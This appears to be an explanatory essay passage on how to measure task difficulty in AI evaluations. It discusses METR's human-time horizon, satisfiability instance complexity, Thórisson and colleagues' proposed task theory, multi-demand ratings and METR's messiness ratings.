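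In some fields, human time may not rank tasks correctly by difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR also notes that in SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though the price should roughly reflect the hours the job takes. METR does not know why.

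### Instances that are hard for computers and people

Complexity theory suggests that some of a task's difficulty comes from the task itself, and that this part varies between instances of the same problem. If difficulty depended only on who does the task, we would have little reason to expect people and machines to find the same tasks hard.

Satisfiability, the problem about logical formulas, is a good example. Suppose the formula is a list of conditions on 20 variables, and each condition involves three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Such a condition excludes one eighth of the 2²⁰ possible assignments, which number about a million. If the conditions are random, the average number of assignments that satisfy all m of them is 2²⁰ × (7/8)^m:

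| Conditions | Average number of solutions | Typical search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | About 5,000 | Short, because solutions are common |
| 86 | About 11 | Long, because there may be few solutions or none |
| 160 | About 0.0006 | Short, because contradictions soon appear |

All three versions are instances of the same NP-complete problem, and adding conditions makes them harder at first and then easier again. Researchers use the term "instance complexity" for how hard such an instance is for computers, as predicted from its measurable features.

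*Computational cognitive requirements of random decision problems* describes experiments on whether instance complexity affects people too. Participants solved instances of satisfiability, the travelling salesman problem or the knapsack problem, which involves deciding whether any selection of items within a weight limit reaches a target value. In all three problems, people did worse on instances with higher complexity. This measure is calculated from the instance alone, so the prediction didn't require timing an expert.

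The experiments support the idea that people and computers share some sources of difficulty. But the experiments only compare instances of the same problem in the same form, and changing the form can affect people more than computers, as happens when the goal is to find the longest round trip instead of the shortest. Instance complexity is also of little use for most of METR's tasks, because nobody can count the possible solutions to "make this program faster" the way they can count assignments of true and false.

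### Describing a task by several demands

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues argue that AI researchers choose test tasks case by case, without knowing how the tasks relate to one another. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can change the wind speed or runway length in a simulation and know what each change means for the aeroplane. Thórisson and colleagues want a theory that would describe tasks by measurable properties in the same way, including the time and energy a task takes, the consequences of errors, how much of the situation is visible, and how long feedback takes to arrive.

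They deliberately leave out the mind of whoever does the task. A measure based on human time cannot do this, because the time depends on the person's skill and background as well as on the task. They also hope to make standard tests unnecessary. If one robot had stacked boxes and another had sorted parcels, a researcher could compare the robots by working out how the tasks differ on each property.

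One measure they propose is the share of all possible sequences of actions that complete the task, which is also the chance that a performer acting at random would succeed. For a lock with a three-digit code, the share is 1 in 1,000. For two such locks in a row, it is 1 in 1,000,000, because the shares multiply. The measure for a large task can therefore be calculated from its parts when listing every sequence would take far too long.

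But the chance of random success is a poor measure of difficulty for a solver that can reason. If someone writes the code on the front of the lock, a random guess still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but anyone who can read will open it on the first try. A useful description of a task would also include the knowledge it requires and the clues it provides. Thórisson and colleagues present their scheme as an outline for physical tasks and do not test whether it predicts how well any system performs.

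A description with several parts can still show differences that a single time hides. Suppose a test consists of one-hour tasks, half of which require specialist knowledge but no vision, and half of which require careful vision but no specialist knowledge. One system always succeeds at the first half and never at the second, and another does the reverse. Both have a 50% horizon of one hour. A law firm and a warehouse would want different systems, but the horizon would not help them choose. If each task were rated for knowledge and for vision, they could predict both systems' results on every task. GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of METR's tasks and always failed at another third, which suggests that real systems differ in similar ways.

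The single class has the same weakness. If people could solve every problem in both halves of the test, all the problems would be AI-easy in Yampolskiy's sense, so the label would not distinguish the tasks that either system can do from those it can't.

But rating tasks on more demands requires more evidence. Ten demands with six levels each allow about 60 million combinations, and METR has 228 tasks. To predict anything, researchers would have to assume that the demands act more or less separately, so that what they learn about vision in one task carries over to others. They would also have to agree on which demands to include and how to rate them. The ratings also don't put tasks in a single order, because whether a task that requires a lot of knowledge and little vision is harder than one that requires little knowledge and a lot of vision depends on who does it.

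METR's messiness ratings are a practical compromise because they keep the time people need as the main scale and add information that completion times don't provide.
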